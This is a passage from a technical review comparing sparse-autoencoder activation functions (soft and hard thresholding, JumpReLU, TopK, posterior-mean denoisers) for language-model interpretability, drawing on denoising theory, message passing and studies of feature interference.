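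Gao and colleagues also used an automatic method to describe each latent by short token patterns, then tested how well the patterns predicted when the latent was active. At similar L0, the patterns for TopK latents had over 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU latents and at least 0.9 times the precision. They take this as evidence that TopK has fewer spurious activations. If so, part of TopK's advantage is better detection, which rescaling and refinement can't provide because they keep the original set of active latents.

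In ablations of the gated autoencoder, removing the magnitude path's separate scale, so that gate and magnitude could differ only by a constant, lowered performance only slightly. This fits the prediction that an L1 penalty mainly subtracts a constant from the activations, with proportional errors playing a smaller part.

### Fidelity at equal L0

The main evidence in the papers that introduced JumpReLU and BatchTopK is reconstruction quality at equal L0. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. They mainly measured how much the model's prediction loss increased when the reconstruction replaced the activation. JumpReLU consistently outperformed the gated design and matched or slightly outperformed TopK.

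Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU at average L0 values of 16, 32 and 64, tuning the JumpReLU penalty to match each target.

| Model | BatchTopK against TopK | BatchTopK against JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Lower reconstruction error and prediction loss in nearly all settings | Lower on both measures at every L0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Better at every L0 | Lower reconstruction error at every L0, but lower prediction loss only at 16 |

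The rankings also depend on the model and the implementation. Gao and colleagues found that TopK and gated autoencoders had about the same reconstruction error with 32,768 latents, and that TopK's lead over ReLU at an L0 of 128 grew as they added latents.

None of these comparisons isolates shrinkage, because comparing at equal L0 already favours rules that leave large values unchanged. JumpReLU and the gated design both apply hard thresholding in the perpendicular case, and the gated design had γ near 1 in the earlier experiments. JumpReLU's advantage in fidelity over the gated design therefore probably has little to do with shrinkage.

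An alternative explanation is that JumpReLU and TopK use more latents that are active on over 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues think that penalizing these latents would plausibly bring JumpReLU's fidelity closer to that of the gated design.

Better reconstruction does not imply better feature estimates, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed with autoencoders whose L0 was too small. The choice of fidelity measure can also make a result look better than it is. Gao and colleagues inserted an autoencoder with 16 million latents into GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the increase in loss caused by deleting the activation, but the model's loss was still equal to that of a language model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

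### Size error and detection error when the truth is known

The error of both hard and soft thresholding comes from missed nonzero values, false alarms and wrong sizes for detected values. The table compares the two rules at s = 3 and σ = 1, with a threshold of 3.10 for both.

| Source of error | Soft threshold | Hard threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Missed nonzero values | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| False alarms | 0.0003 | 0.021 |
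| Size of detected values | 0.127 | 0.019 |
| Total | 0.235 | 0.147 |

Replacing soft thresholding with hard thresholding removes the subtraction and cuts the size error by 85%. Both rules detect the same values, so missed values add the same error under each. False alarms add more error under hard thresholding because they are no longer shrunk. Missed values make up 73% of the error that remains with hard thresholding.

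The detected values are still biased after the change. Soft thresholding underestimates their sizes by 2.6 on average, and hard thresholding overestimates them by 0.5 because the readings that pass the threshold are too large on average. At s = 10, with both thresholds at 3.26, the underestimate is 3.2 and the overestimate is 0.1. A JumpReLU or TopK latent that follows the hard rule therefore removes almost all of the size error when features are strong, and replaces a large underestimate with a smaller overestimate when they are weak.

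## Can an autoencoder use the posterior mean itself?

An autoencoder could use the posterior mean as its activation function, but the code would no longer be sparse, because the posterior mean is exactly zero only when the reading is zero. The posterior mean also rises smoothly, whereas a JumpReLU or TopK latent jumps from zero to its full reading at the threshold.

### A smooth activation with three parameters

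The posterior mean is the reading multiplied by the Wiener gain and the inclusion probability. As an activation function it is

h(y) = κy · S(a + κy²/(2σ²)), with a = log(ε/(1 − ε)) + ½ log(1 − κ),

where S(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Each latent would learn its own ε, s and σ instead of a single threshold. For s = 3 and σ = 1, the gain κ is 0.9, the constant a is −4.10 and the coefficient of y² is 0.45. For s = 10, they are 0.99, −5.25 and 0.495. Because the curve has no jump, ordinary gradients reach all three parameters, and training does not need JumpReLU's straight-through estimator.

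But in an autoencoder with 16,384 such latents, practically all would be active on every input, most at tiny values. A sparse code also needs a cut-off below which a latent returns 0.

By the excess-MSE identity, setting a reading y to zero instead of returning m(y) adds m(y)² to the expected squared error. If only a limited number of latents can be active, they should therefore be the ones with the largest readings. For those readings, m(y) is still the best value to return. The table adds this estimator, the posterior mean with a cut-off, to the earlier comparison at equal sparsity for s = 3.

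| Share of readings kept | Common cut-off | Soft MSE | Hard MSE | Posterior mean with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 1 | 1 | 0.118 |
| 5.0% | 2.21 | 0.162 | 0.253 | 0.120 |
| 3.2% | 2.52 | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.122 |
| 1.8% | 3.10 | 0.235 | 0.147 | 0.134 |

Zeroing about 97% of the readings raises the posterior mean's error by only 4%, because the values it discards are so small. A stricter limit raises the error more, since it removes readings that have a substantial chance of coming from a nonzero value. The cut-off also brings back a jump in the output, from 0 to 0.51 at a reading of 2.52, where hard thresholding jumps from 0 to 2.52.

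### One-bit compression of sparse data

Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders*, prove that the function after the last matrix multiplication can determine whether an autoencoder benefits from sparsity at all. Their input x is a vector of d independent Bernoulli–Gaussian numbers with s² = 1/ε, so the average of each squared entry is 1 at every sparsity level. The encoder computes n signs,

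z = sign(Bx),

and a linear decoder returns Az. The compression rate is r = n/d, and the loss is the squared error per entry. They chose the sign function because an encoder with a smooth activation can shrink its weights until the network behaves almost linearly.

Here the input is sparse numbers and the code is dense, the reverse of a sparse autoencoder. A language model's activation vector is similarly a dense code for its sparse features. The decoder recovers the sparse numbers from the code, so it corresponds to a sparse autoencoder's encoder.

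For dense Gaussian data, earlier work had found that the best loss with r ≤ 1 is

1 − 2r/π,

which is 0.68 at r = 0.5 and 0.36 at r = 1. Kögler and colleagues prove that, for r < 1 and large d, gradient descent on sparse data follows the same path as on dense data and ends at the same loss. The version of gradient descent they analyse finds the best A exactly at each step, keeps the rows of B at length 1 and adds a tiny amount of noise to the gradient. Each row of B mixes so many entries that the effect of the random zeros averages out. The encoder ends up as a random rotation, with nothing in it that reflects ε.

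The scalar problem explains why a linear decoder cannot do better with such an encoder. After the decoder multiplies the signs by the transpose of B, each output is a scaled copy of the corresponding signal entry plus Gaussian noise. Dividing by the scale gives X plus noise of variance π/(2r) − 1. A linear decoder can only multiply this by a constant, and the error of the best constant depends on the average of X² but not on how often X is zero. The error is exactly 1 − 2r/π because that average is always 1 here.

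Kögler and colleagues then apply a function f to each decoder output. They prove that if the encoder is a random rotation and f has bounded slope, the loss tends to the scalar MSE of f in this denoising problem. The best f is therefore the posterior mean. It gives a strictly lower loss than the linear decoder at every ε below 1, because the posterior mean of a Bernoulli–Gaussian signal is nonlinear.

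Their paper shows the gains as curves. The losses in the table come from evaluating the scalar formula. The table also includes the best soft threshold as a choice of f.

| ε | r | Linear decoder | Best soft threshold | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.363 | 0.302 | 0.295 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.363 | 0.098 | 0.063 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.682 | 0.300 | 0.253 |

The last row has a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.06, almost the same as the s = 3 example. Any sensible sparse rule gives most of the improvement over the linear decoder, and soft thresholding achieves 89% of it in that row. A sparse autoencoder already has a nonlinearity at this point, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns.

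In simulations with d = 100 and ε = 0.4, Kögler and colleagues trained the encoder, the decoder and f together, using

f(y) = α₁y + α₂ tanh(α₃y).

The trained losses matched the posterior-mean prediction and lay below 1 − 2r/π. For large readings, this f is a straight line plus a constant, so with a negative α₂ it resembles a smoothed soft threshold with a gain. It could match the optimum partly because the test was easy, since even the best soft threshold comes within 3% of the posterior mean at ε = 0.4 and r = 1.

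They also trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of dogs, after whitening them (removing the correlations between pixels) and setting random pixels to zero. The linear decoder again had a loss of 1 − 2r/π. Adding f lowered the loss on the masked images below the loss on the unmasked ones, and both losses matched the posterior-mean prediction for Laplace-distributed pixels.

The linear decoder does benefit from some other kinds of sparse data. If the nonzero entries are all ±1/√ε and more than 64% of entries are nonzero, gradient descent eventually finds an encoder in which each sign records a single entry. For Bernoulli–Gaussian data, this encoder is never better than a rotation, because the average absolute value of the entries is too small.

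A three-layer decoder lowered the loss further. It estimates x, uses that estimate to correct the code, and then estimates x again from the corrected code. At ε = 0.3, its loss was close to the smallest possible for a random rotation.

### Posterior means in an iterative algorithm

Ito and colleagues use the same function in TISTA, a compressed sensing method. The standard method, ISTA, is proximal gradient descent with an L1 penalty, and it alternates gradient steps with soft thresholding. TISTA replaces the soft threshold with the Bernoulli–Gaussian posterior mean and learns the size of each gradient step.

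The posterior mean depends on the noise variance, which changes as the estimate improves. TISTA recalculates this variance in every iteration from the remaining measurement error. An autoencoder latent with a single learned σ would instead use the same noise variance for every input.

TISTA with T rounds learns T step sizes plus one ε and one s. LISTA, an earlier trainable version of ISTA with soft thresholds, learns whole matrices. For 500 unknowns, 250 measurements and seven rounds, TISTA has 9 parameters and LISTA has about 2.6 million.

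Ito and colleagues tested these methods on signals with ε = 0.1 and s = 1, at a measurement signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB (10,000 in power). TISTA took 5 rounds to reduce the squared error to a thousandth of the signal's squared size, while LISTA took 10. TISTA also converged much faster than approximate message passing with a soft threshold.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the activation function, because the methods also differ in how they take their steps and estimate the noise. Orthogonal approximate message passing, which also used a function based on the posterior mean, reached the same error in 6 rounds. After 5 rounds its squared error was 3.8 times TISTA's, so step sizes matter even when both methods use the same prior.

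TISTA learned a slab variance of about 3.7 when the true value was 1, and an ε between 0.08 and 0.09 when the true value was 0.1. Training these two parameters still improved accuracy. An autoencoder that learned ε and s for each latent could therefore reconstruct well even if those values did not match how often its features occur or how large they are.

TISTA also recovered handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly zero but not independent. On one image, its MSE was 0.0091 after 8 rounds, compared with 0.0148 for orthogonal message passing after 100. TISTA had learned its prior from the training images, while the other method used fixed values.

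### Latents with an inclusion probability

The encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a probability distribution for each latent instead of a single value. *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (Solomon, Leburu and Chung, 2026) uses an existing version in which this distribution is a spike and slab. For each latent, the encoder outputs an inclusion probability ω, a mean μ and a standard deviation δ. The latent is 0 with probability 1 − ω and otherwise comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation δ.

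The exact posterior of a Bernoulli–Gaussian number has this form, with ω = π(y), μ = κy and δ² = κσ². During training the decoder receives random samples from the distribution, some of which are exactly zero. The latent's mean, ωμ, is the posterior mean and is generally not zero. The model can therefore represent the optimal estimate as the mean and a sparse code as the samples.

The training objective adds a cost for moving away from a prior in which each latent is nonzero with probability ρ and has a standard normal slab:

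ω(μ² + δ² − 1 − log δ²)/2 + ω log(ω/ρ) + (1 − ω) log((1 − ω)/(1 − ρ)).

For a latent that is certainly active, the KL term becomes log(1/ρ) + (μ² + δ² − 1 − log δ²)/2. The log(1/ρ) part is a fixed penalty for being active, like an L0 penalty, and equals 3.0 when ρ = 0.05. The μ² part shrinks values proportionally. Neither part subtracts a constant from large values, as an L1 penalty would.

Solomon and colleagues pair this sparse model of the clean data with an ordinary variational autoencoder for the measurements, and learn a mapping between the two models' latents. They tested the method on filling in missing parts of images, computed tomography and recovering the initial state of a heat equation. They report competitive reconstructions, with uncertainty concentrated in the features that the active latents represent. None of the experiments used a language model.

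Vafaii and colleagues did test a language model. Their method, BeFOND, gives each latent an inclusion probability but no size. A feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength, which the length of its decoder direction determines. BeFOND has no encoder, and instead adjusts the probabilities separately for each input. In the simplest version, with noise variance σ² and input v, these updates settle where

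log-odds of i = prior log-odds + (dᵢ·v − ½‖dᵢ‖²)/σ² − Σ rⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ)/σ²,

where rⱼ is the inclusion probability of latent j and the sum runs over all other latents. The last term subtracts evidence that other latents already explain. In the earlier example of two directions with a dot product of 0.3, it cancels latent 1's false reading of 0.3 as r₂ approaches 1.

The method uses natural gradients, which measure a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the parameters. For the decoder, this is meant to compensate for the small updates that rare features receive. With ordinary gradients, a feature present on 0.1% of inputs produces updates about a thousandth as large as those from a feature that is always present. Vafaii and colleagues prove that natural gradients remove this difference under idealised conditions, in which the model's prior statistics match the inferred ones.

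On synthetic data with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, BeFOND recovered feature directions and detected rare features better than the baselines. Without interactions between latents, recovery got worse as the features overlapped more.

They then trained on 50 million activation vectors from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. One test measured how accurately a single latent could classify text, averaged over 113 tasks. Another, called RAVEL, measured whether changing latents altered one attribute of an entity while preserving the others. The table gives the results for autoencoders with 524,288 latents.

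| Method | Single-latent accuracy | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| BatchTopK | 0.773 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.774 | 0.743 |
| Inclusion probabilities with a standard optimiser | 0.751 | 0.685 |

The baseline in the last row also infers an inclusion probability for each latent over repeated steps, but it learns its decoder with Adam, a standard optimiser, and does worse than BatchTopK. Inclusion probabilities alone therefore do not explain BeFOND's advantage, which depends on how it infers and learns them. With five latents per classification task, BeFOND's lead over BatchTopK shrinks to 0.003 (0.817 against 0.814). BeFOND also takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

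For the language-model tests, Vafaii and colleagues set probabilities of 0.5 or below to zero, so the tested code was a posterior mean with a cut-off. Before rescaling by the decoder length, every remaining value lay between 0.5 and 1, so it represented confidence that a feature was present rather than the feature's strength. These results are evidence of better detection, but they don't show whether estimating sizes more accurately helps.

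### Training without the clean signal

The evidence for the Bernoulli–Gaussian posterior mean comes from networks trained with the true sparse signal. Kögler and colleagues' autoencoder takes the signal as its input, and TISTA trains on pairs of signals and measurements. A sparse autoencoder for a language model is trained only on activation vectors. If it minimised reconstruction error alone, its latents would not learn to remove noise that no other latent represents, and κ and the inclusion probability would move towards 1.

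Tweedie's formula may offer a way around this, because it requires only the density of the readings and the noise variance. One could freeze a trained encoder, collect each latent's values before the activation function, and fit a mixture of two normal distributions to them by maximum likelihood, with ε, s and σ as the parameters. The fit would then give the activation h(y) without any clean signal. Its accuracy would depend on whether the readings follow such a mixture. None of these four papers tests this on a language model.

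If the model held, the scalar example suggests that the gain over hard thresholding would be modest. The MSE falls by about 9% at s = 3 with 1.8% of readings kept, and by only 11% at s = 10 even without a cut-off.

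## Does interference in a language model behave like Gaussian noise?

The comparison of soft thresholding, hard thresholding and the posterior mean assumes that the noise is Gaussian with a known, constant size and does not depend on whether the feature is present. It also assumes that features occur independently and that their nonzero sizes follow a known distribution. In a language model, part of the noise in a latent's reading is interference from other features, whose contributions can add up or cancel, as Vafaii and colleagues note.

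### Many features in random directions

The assumptions hold best when K features point in random directions in d dimensions and occur independently. Let k of them be active on an average input, with nonzero sizes whose root mean square is s. Two random directions have a dot product with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Each active feature therefore adds a variance of about s²/d to every other reading, which gives

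σ² = ks²/d and s/σ = √(d/k).

The signal-to-noise ratio depends only on the number of dimensions per active feature. If features cannot be negative, the interference also has a constant average, which the autoencoder's offset can subtract.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Small sets of latents classified text best when L0 was around 200. If about 200 features are active, the signal-to-noise ratio is √(2304/200), or about 3.4. This estimate is rough because L0 may differ from the number of active features.

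The table applies the scalar formulas to 32,768 features in 2,304 dimensions, with each rule at its best setting. Each error is a fraction of the features' total squared size, so always estimating 0 would give an error of 1.

| Active features | s/σ | Soft threshold | Hard threshold | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.8 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 3.4 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
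| 400 | 2.4 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Hard thresholding works better than soft thresholding with 200 active features, but worse with 400. The ranking also differs between features in the same model. With 200 features active, a feature half as strong as the others has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.7, half of theirs, so soft thresholding works better for it.

A better arrangement of directions could hardly reduce the interference. With K directions in d dimensions, the average squared dot product is at least (K − d)/(d(K − 1)), which here is 93% of the value for random directions. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) prove bounds on how much superposition can lower the loss of a toy autoencoder that decodes with an odd power m, such as the cube. Their construction uses dᵐ directions whose dot products are all at most a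 constant times 1/√d. The upper and lower bounds match only when at most about one of these directions is active on average. Interference is then not a sum of many terms, so the result supports the size of the overlaps but not the Gaussian shape of the interference.

The shape of the interference depends on k, the number of active features. For independent features with Gaussian sizes, its excess kurtosis, which measures how much heavier its tails are than a Gaussian's, is about 9/k. This is 0.045 with 200 active features and 3 with three active features, the same as for a Laplace distribution. With 200, the heavier tails cause about 30% more false alarms above the best hard threshold, but this adds only about 4% to the MSE.

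Interference can be much larger on rare inputs than on average. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) bounds the tail of the interference by one that falls at least as fast as a Gaussian's, and adds a variance term for interference to the variance of any other noise. However, a guarantee for every possible set of k active features needs a dimension that grows like k². With k = 200, the sum of the contributions would be about 14 times larger if they all had the same sign than if their signs were random. The Gaussian model describes typical inputs but isn't enough for a guarantee that covers every input.

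### Noise that grows with the number of active features

The formula σ² = ks²/d also means that the noise level varies with k. If features are independent, k and therefore σ vary little. But if one input has four times as many active features as another, the standard deviation of its interference is twice as large.

This changes the comparison between a fixed threshold and TopK. When more features are active, TopK's threshold rises, but with constant noise the best threshold falls. When the noise is interference, the best threshold rises too. The next table uses the same 32,768 features and gives thresholds in units of s.

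| Active features | Best hard threshold | Threshold from keeping 45 readings | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 1.11 | 1.27 | 0.82 |

Keeping 45 readings is best when 100 features are active. In the other two rows, TopK moves its threshold too far but stays closer to the best value than the fixed threshold. A JumpReLU latent can't adjust its threshold this way, and neither can a BatchTopK latent after training. The adjustment favours TopK only if the extra features are independent and overlap at random.

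### Repeated passes

Further passes can subtract interference that a single-pass encoder leaves in its latents. Approximate message passing (AMP) does this while keeping the remaining disturbance close to Gaussian. In the notation for autoencoders, with activation vector v and the true directions as the columns of D, Donoho and colleagues define the iteration as

readings = x + Dᵀr,
new x = η(readings),
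new r = v − D·(new x) + b·r.

Here x is the current estimate of the features and r is the part of the activation still unexplained. The method starts with x = 0 and r = v, so its first readings are the projections Dᵀv, the same ones an encoder with the true directions would compute.

The term b·r is the correction. The new estimate depends on the same directions that will produce the next readings, so without it, errors from one pass would feed into the next and build up. The coefficient b is the sum of the slopes of η at all the readings, divided by d. For soft thresholding, b is the number of values kept divided by d.

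With random directions and many features, the correction term makes the readings on every pass behave like the true values plus Gaussian noise. If v contains no other noise, the variance on the next pass is K/d times the MSE per feature on the current one. In this ideal case, a one-pass encoder doesn't need a correction term because nothing has been fed back yet, but it misses the later, less noisy passes. With 200 active features, the first pass of soft thresholding leaves 37% of the interference variance, and the posterior mean leaves 29%.

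Donoho and colleagues show that, in the limit of many features and without other noise, AMP recovers every value exactly when d/K is larger than the denoiser's minimax MSE. With 32,768 features, d/K is 0.070, and the minimax MSE of soft thresholding is 0.042 when 200 features are active. Repeated soft thresholding therefore succeeds where one pass of the posterior mean still leaves 29% of the squared size as error. In this setting, the number of passes matters more than the choice of activation function. With a million features and the same 200 active, however, d/K is 0.0023, just below soft thresholding's minimax MSE of 0.0024, so the condition for exact recovery no longer holds.

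### Hard thresholding inside the iteration

Most proofs for AMP require a continuous denoiser, which excludes hard thresholding. *On the State Evolution of Approximate Message Passing with Discontinuous Denoisers* (Ranasinghe, Takahashi and de Abreu, 2026) shows that the usual coefficient b is wrong for discontinuous denoisers, because it averages the slope only where the slope exists and so misses the jumps. The correct average adds, for each jump, its height times the density of the readings at that point.

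The usual formula for b omits the contribution of the hard threshold's two jumps, which can be larger than the term it includes. With 200 active features, the best hard threshold is 3.77σ. At that threshold, the usual formula gives b = 0.027 and the jumps add 0.077, so the correct value is 0.104.

Ranasinghe and colleagues prove that AMP with the corrected coefficient follows the scalar theory. The proof assumes independent Gaussian matrix entries, some measurement noise, a fixed number of passes, and a denoiser that is chosen in advance and has finitely many jumps. It covers hard thresholding of Bernoulli–Gaussian signals at fixed thresholds. The paper leaves thresholds that the algorithm sets from the data, such as TopK's, for future work.

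Their simulations use a different rule with jumps, which rounds each reading to the nearest of 4 or 8 allowed values. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, so the usual correction coefficient is exactly zero. With that coefficient, about 80% of the 8-valued symbols were wrong at every noise level. When the coefficient included the jumps, the error rate at a signal-to-noise ratio of 24 dB was 0.051%, compared with 0.048% for the posterior mean. This result doesn't change the one-pass ranking, but it shows that hard thresholding can be used over several passes if the correction accounts for its jump.

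### Interference from features that occur together

Real features do not occur independently. A token about a dog is likely to activate several related features, whose directions may overlap systematically. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes two regimes. When features are sparse and weakly correlated, interference is approximately uncorrelated with the feature it disturbs, as the scalar model assumes. When features are strongly correlated, the network can arrange their directions so that interference reinforces the signal.

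For example, suppose that two features always occur together at the same size, and their directions have a dot product of 0.9. When both have size 1, each reading is 1.9. Dividing by 1.9 gives the exact value, so no threshold is needed to remove this interference.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure how much of this occurs in trained autoencoders. For two latents with decoder directions dᵢ and dⱼ and values hᵢ and hⱼ, they define the effective interference as

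(dᵢ·dⱼ) × E[hᵢhⱼ].

The second factor is the share of inputs on which both latents are active, times the average product of their values on those inputs. Two directions can therefore overlap strongly without causing interference if their latents are never active together.

In TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M with 16,384 latents and a sparsity of 40, positive and negative cross-terms together made up 40–50% of the squared length of the reconstruction when the encoder and decoder had separate weights. A total this large is not evidence against the random model, since forty independent latents with half-normal sizes and random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions would give about 70%. But the positive and negative terms cancel in the random model, while in the trained autoencoders they left a net positive contribution of 15–25%. Latents that are active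 together therefore tend to point in similar directions.

Interference with a positive average can change the ranking of the rules. Suppose that other features add m on average to a reading when its own feature is active. The best estimate for a strong, clearly present feature is then about y − m instead of y. At s = 10, the best soft threshold is 1.46 noise standard deviations. If m = 1 in the same units, soft thresholding returns large values that are 0.46 too small on average, and hard thresholding returns them 1 too large. Soft thresholding has the smaller bias whenever m is more than half its threshold.

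A hard threshold that also subtracts m does better than either, and trained encoders learn something similar. For autoencoders whose encoder directions equal their decoder directions, Costa and Tolooshams derive the bias that would cancel the average interference while a latent is active. The learned biases matched it closely, with average differences of 0.04–0.05 for TopK and BatchTopK and 0.11–0.14 for JumpReLU and Matryoshka. When they replaced the bias with a learned gain, the gain fell below 1 for latents with positive interference. A negative bias in a JumpReLU or TopK latent may therefore be the right correction for features that occur together, rather than the kind of shrinkage an L1 penalty causes. The bias cancels only the average interference, which still varies from input to input.

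Separate encoder weights can also reduce interference. In the random model, the activation varies about equally in every direction, so no linear reading has a better signal-to-noise ratio than the projection onto the feature's own direction. When features are correlated, a different direction can be better. In the trained autoencoders, latents that were often active together had overlapping decoder directions, but the encoder direction of one was nearly perpendicular to the decoder direction of the other. This reduces the noise before any activation function is applied, which helps all the rules.

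### Latents that mix correlated features

Correlation also affects which directions an autoencoder learns. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two perpendicular features of size 1. In one experiment, feature 1 was active on 25% of inputs, and feature 2 was active on a fifth of those inputs and no others. The latent learned feature 1 plus about a quarter as much of feature 2. This is close to the direction with the smallest squared error, which is tilted 13° towards feature 2, a ratio of 0.24. Perpendicular features do not interfere with each other's readings, so this error does not come from noise or thresholds.

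The sparsity penalty can sometimes prevent mixing. When feature 2 was merely more likely to be active alongside feature 1, a strong L1 penalty produced the correct latent but a weak one did not, because the mixed latent is active slightly more often. When the features were anticorrelated, the latent included a negative amount of feature 2, and raising the penalty did not help.

To measure mixing in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones learned, the old latents' decoder directions should move along the new ones. On Gemma 2 2B, they moved more than chance would produce at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much more at 4,096 and below. Both L1 and BatchTopK autoencoders mixed features, but BatchTopK autoencoders mixed more. Comparing only the scalar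 rules therefore overstates the advantage of hard thresholding when the autoencoder is too narrow.

A wrong L0 has a similar effect even when there are enough latents. In a toy model with five perpendicular features and two active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training from the correct solution with L0 set to 1.8 instead of 2. The latents moved away from that solution, and those for the four features correlated with the first each acquired a component of the first feature. Starting with L0 too low and raising it during training left many latents wrong, whereas starting too high and lowering it recovered the correct features. They also found that many publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100, and concluded that L0 is too low in most of them.

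An activation function cannot correct a wrong direction, so this evidence does not favour either soft or hard thresholding. It does show a difference between two versions of hard thresholding, JumpReLU and BatchTopK. In a toy model with 11 active features, JumpReLU autoencoders settled near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalties. On Gemma 2 2B, they classified text much better than BatchTopK autoencoders when L0 was high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU's separate threshold for each latent explains the difference.

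### Penalties that assume independence

The scalar posterior mean uses the same inclusion rate ε for a feature on every input. Autoencoder training makes a similar assumption when its penalty is a sum over tokens. Such a penalty corresponds to a prior that is a product over tokens, because exp(−a − b) = exp(−a)·exp(−b), so knowing that a feature is active on one token gives no information about whether it is active on the next. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* makes this point for image patches and cites earlier work by Lubana and colleagues that makes it for language models.

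Information from other tokens can greatly change the estimate for a single reading. With s = 3, σ = 1 and ε = 0.05, a reading of 2.5 has a 22% chance of coming from a nonzero value, and the posterior mean is 0.49. If the feature is active on the previous token and this raises ε to 0.5, the chance rises to 84% and the posterior mean to 1.89. The reading at which a nonzero value becomes more likely than not falls from 3.02 to 1.60. Any rule that uses only one reading at a time, including the scalar posterior mean, leaves out this information.

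The paper tests the idea on DINOv2, a vision model in which neighbouring patches predict each other's activations better than random patches from the same image do. The paper's autoencoder splits each patch's code into a part that varies smoothly between neighbours and a sparse local part. On synthetic data with known features, it recovered the features better in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, it made features more interpretable but reconstruction worse. The interpretability gain appeared with all four sparsity methods tested, so it comes from using context and does not depend on which of them is used. The experiments don't test whether language-model autoencoders would gain as much.

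### Shrinkage without a penalty

Interference can also make features too small even when training includes no sparsity penalty. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* analyses autoencoders trained only on reconstruction error. It assumes that features sharing dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in toy models of superposition. Under this assumption, the best encoder directions are the true ones, but the latents still give wrong values.

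Features in opposite directions cancel, as in the earlier example of two features in one dimension, and this can change which feature looks largest. If two opposite features have sizes 1.0 and 0.8, their latents return 0.2 and 0. A perpendicular feature of size 0.5, which its latent returns correctly, then looks larger than either. Three features at 120° to each other also partly cancel. If their sizes are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their latents return 0.3, 0 and 0.

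Both examples involve several active features that partly cancel. If only one feature is active at a time, its own latent recovers its value exactly, and the other latents have inputs of zero or less, which the ReLU sets to zero. The paper proves that as the probability of a feature being active goes to 0, the true directions become optimal and the latents recover the features exactly. With as many latents as features, this solution is unique up to the order of the latents.

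The condition that only one feature is active at a time is strict. If each feature is independently active on 5% of inputs, then on 5% of the inputs where a feature in an opposite pair is active, its partner is active too, and the feature's recovered value is too small or zero. In a language model with 200 active features, a feature is almost never active alone. The polygons are also a special case, because nearly all the interference between thousands of features comes from small overlaps of both signs.

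The theory does not change the ranking of the rules. With one active feature and no positive interference, a ReLU with zero bias, a JumpReLU with a low threshold and a TopK latent with k = 1 all return the exact value. When several features are active, replacing the L1 penalty cannot restore what they have cancelled in each other's readings. In the first example, the activation contains only the difference between the two opposite features, 0.2, so even a method that uses every reading could not distinguish sizes of 1.0 and 0.8 from sizes of 0.2 and 0 without knowing which sizes are likely.
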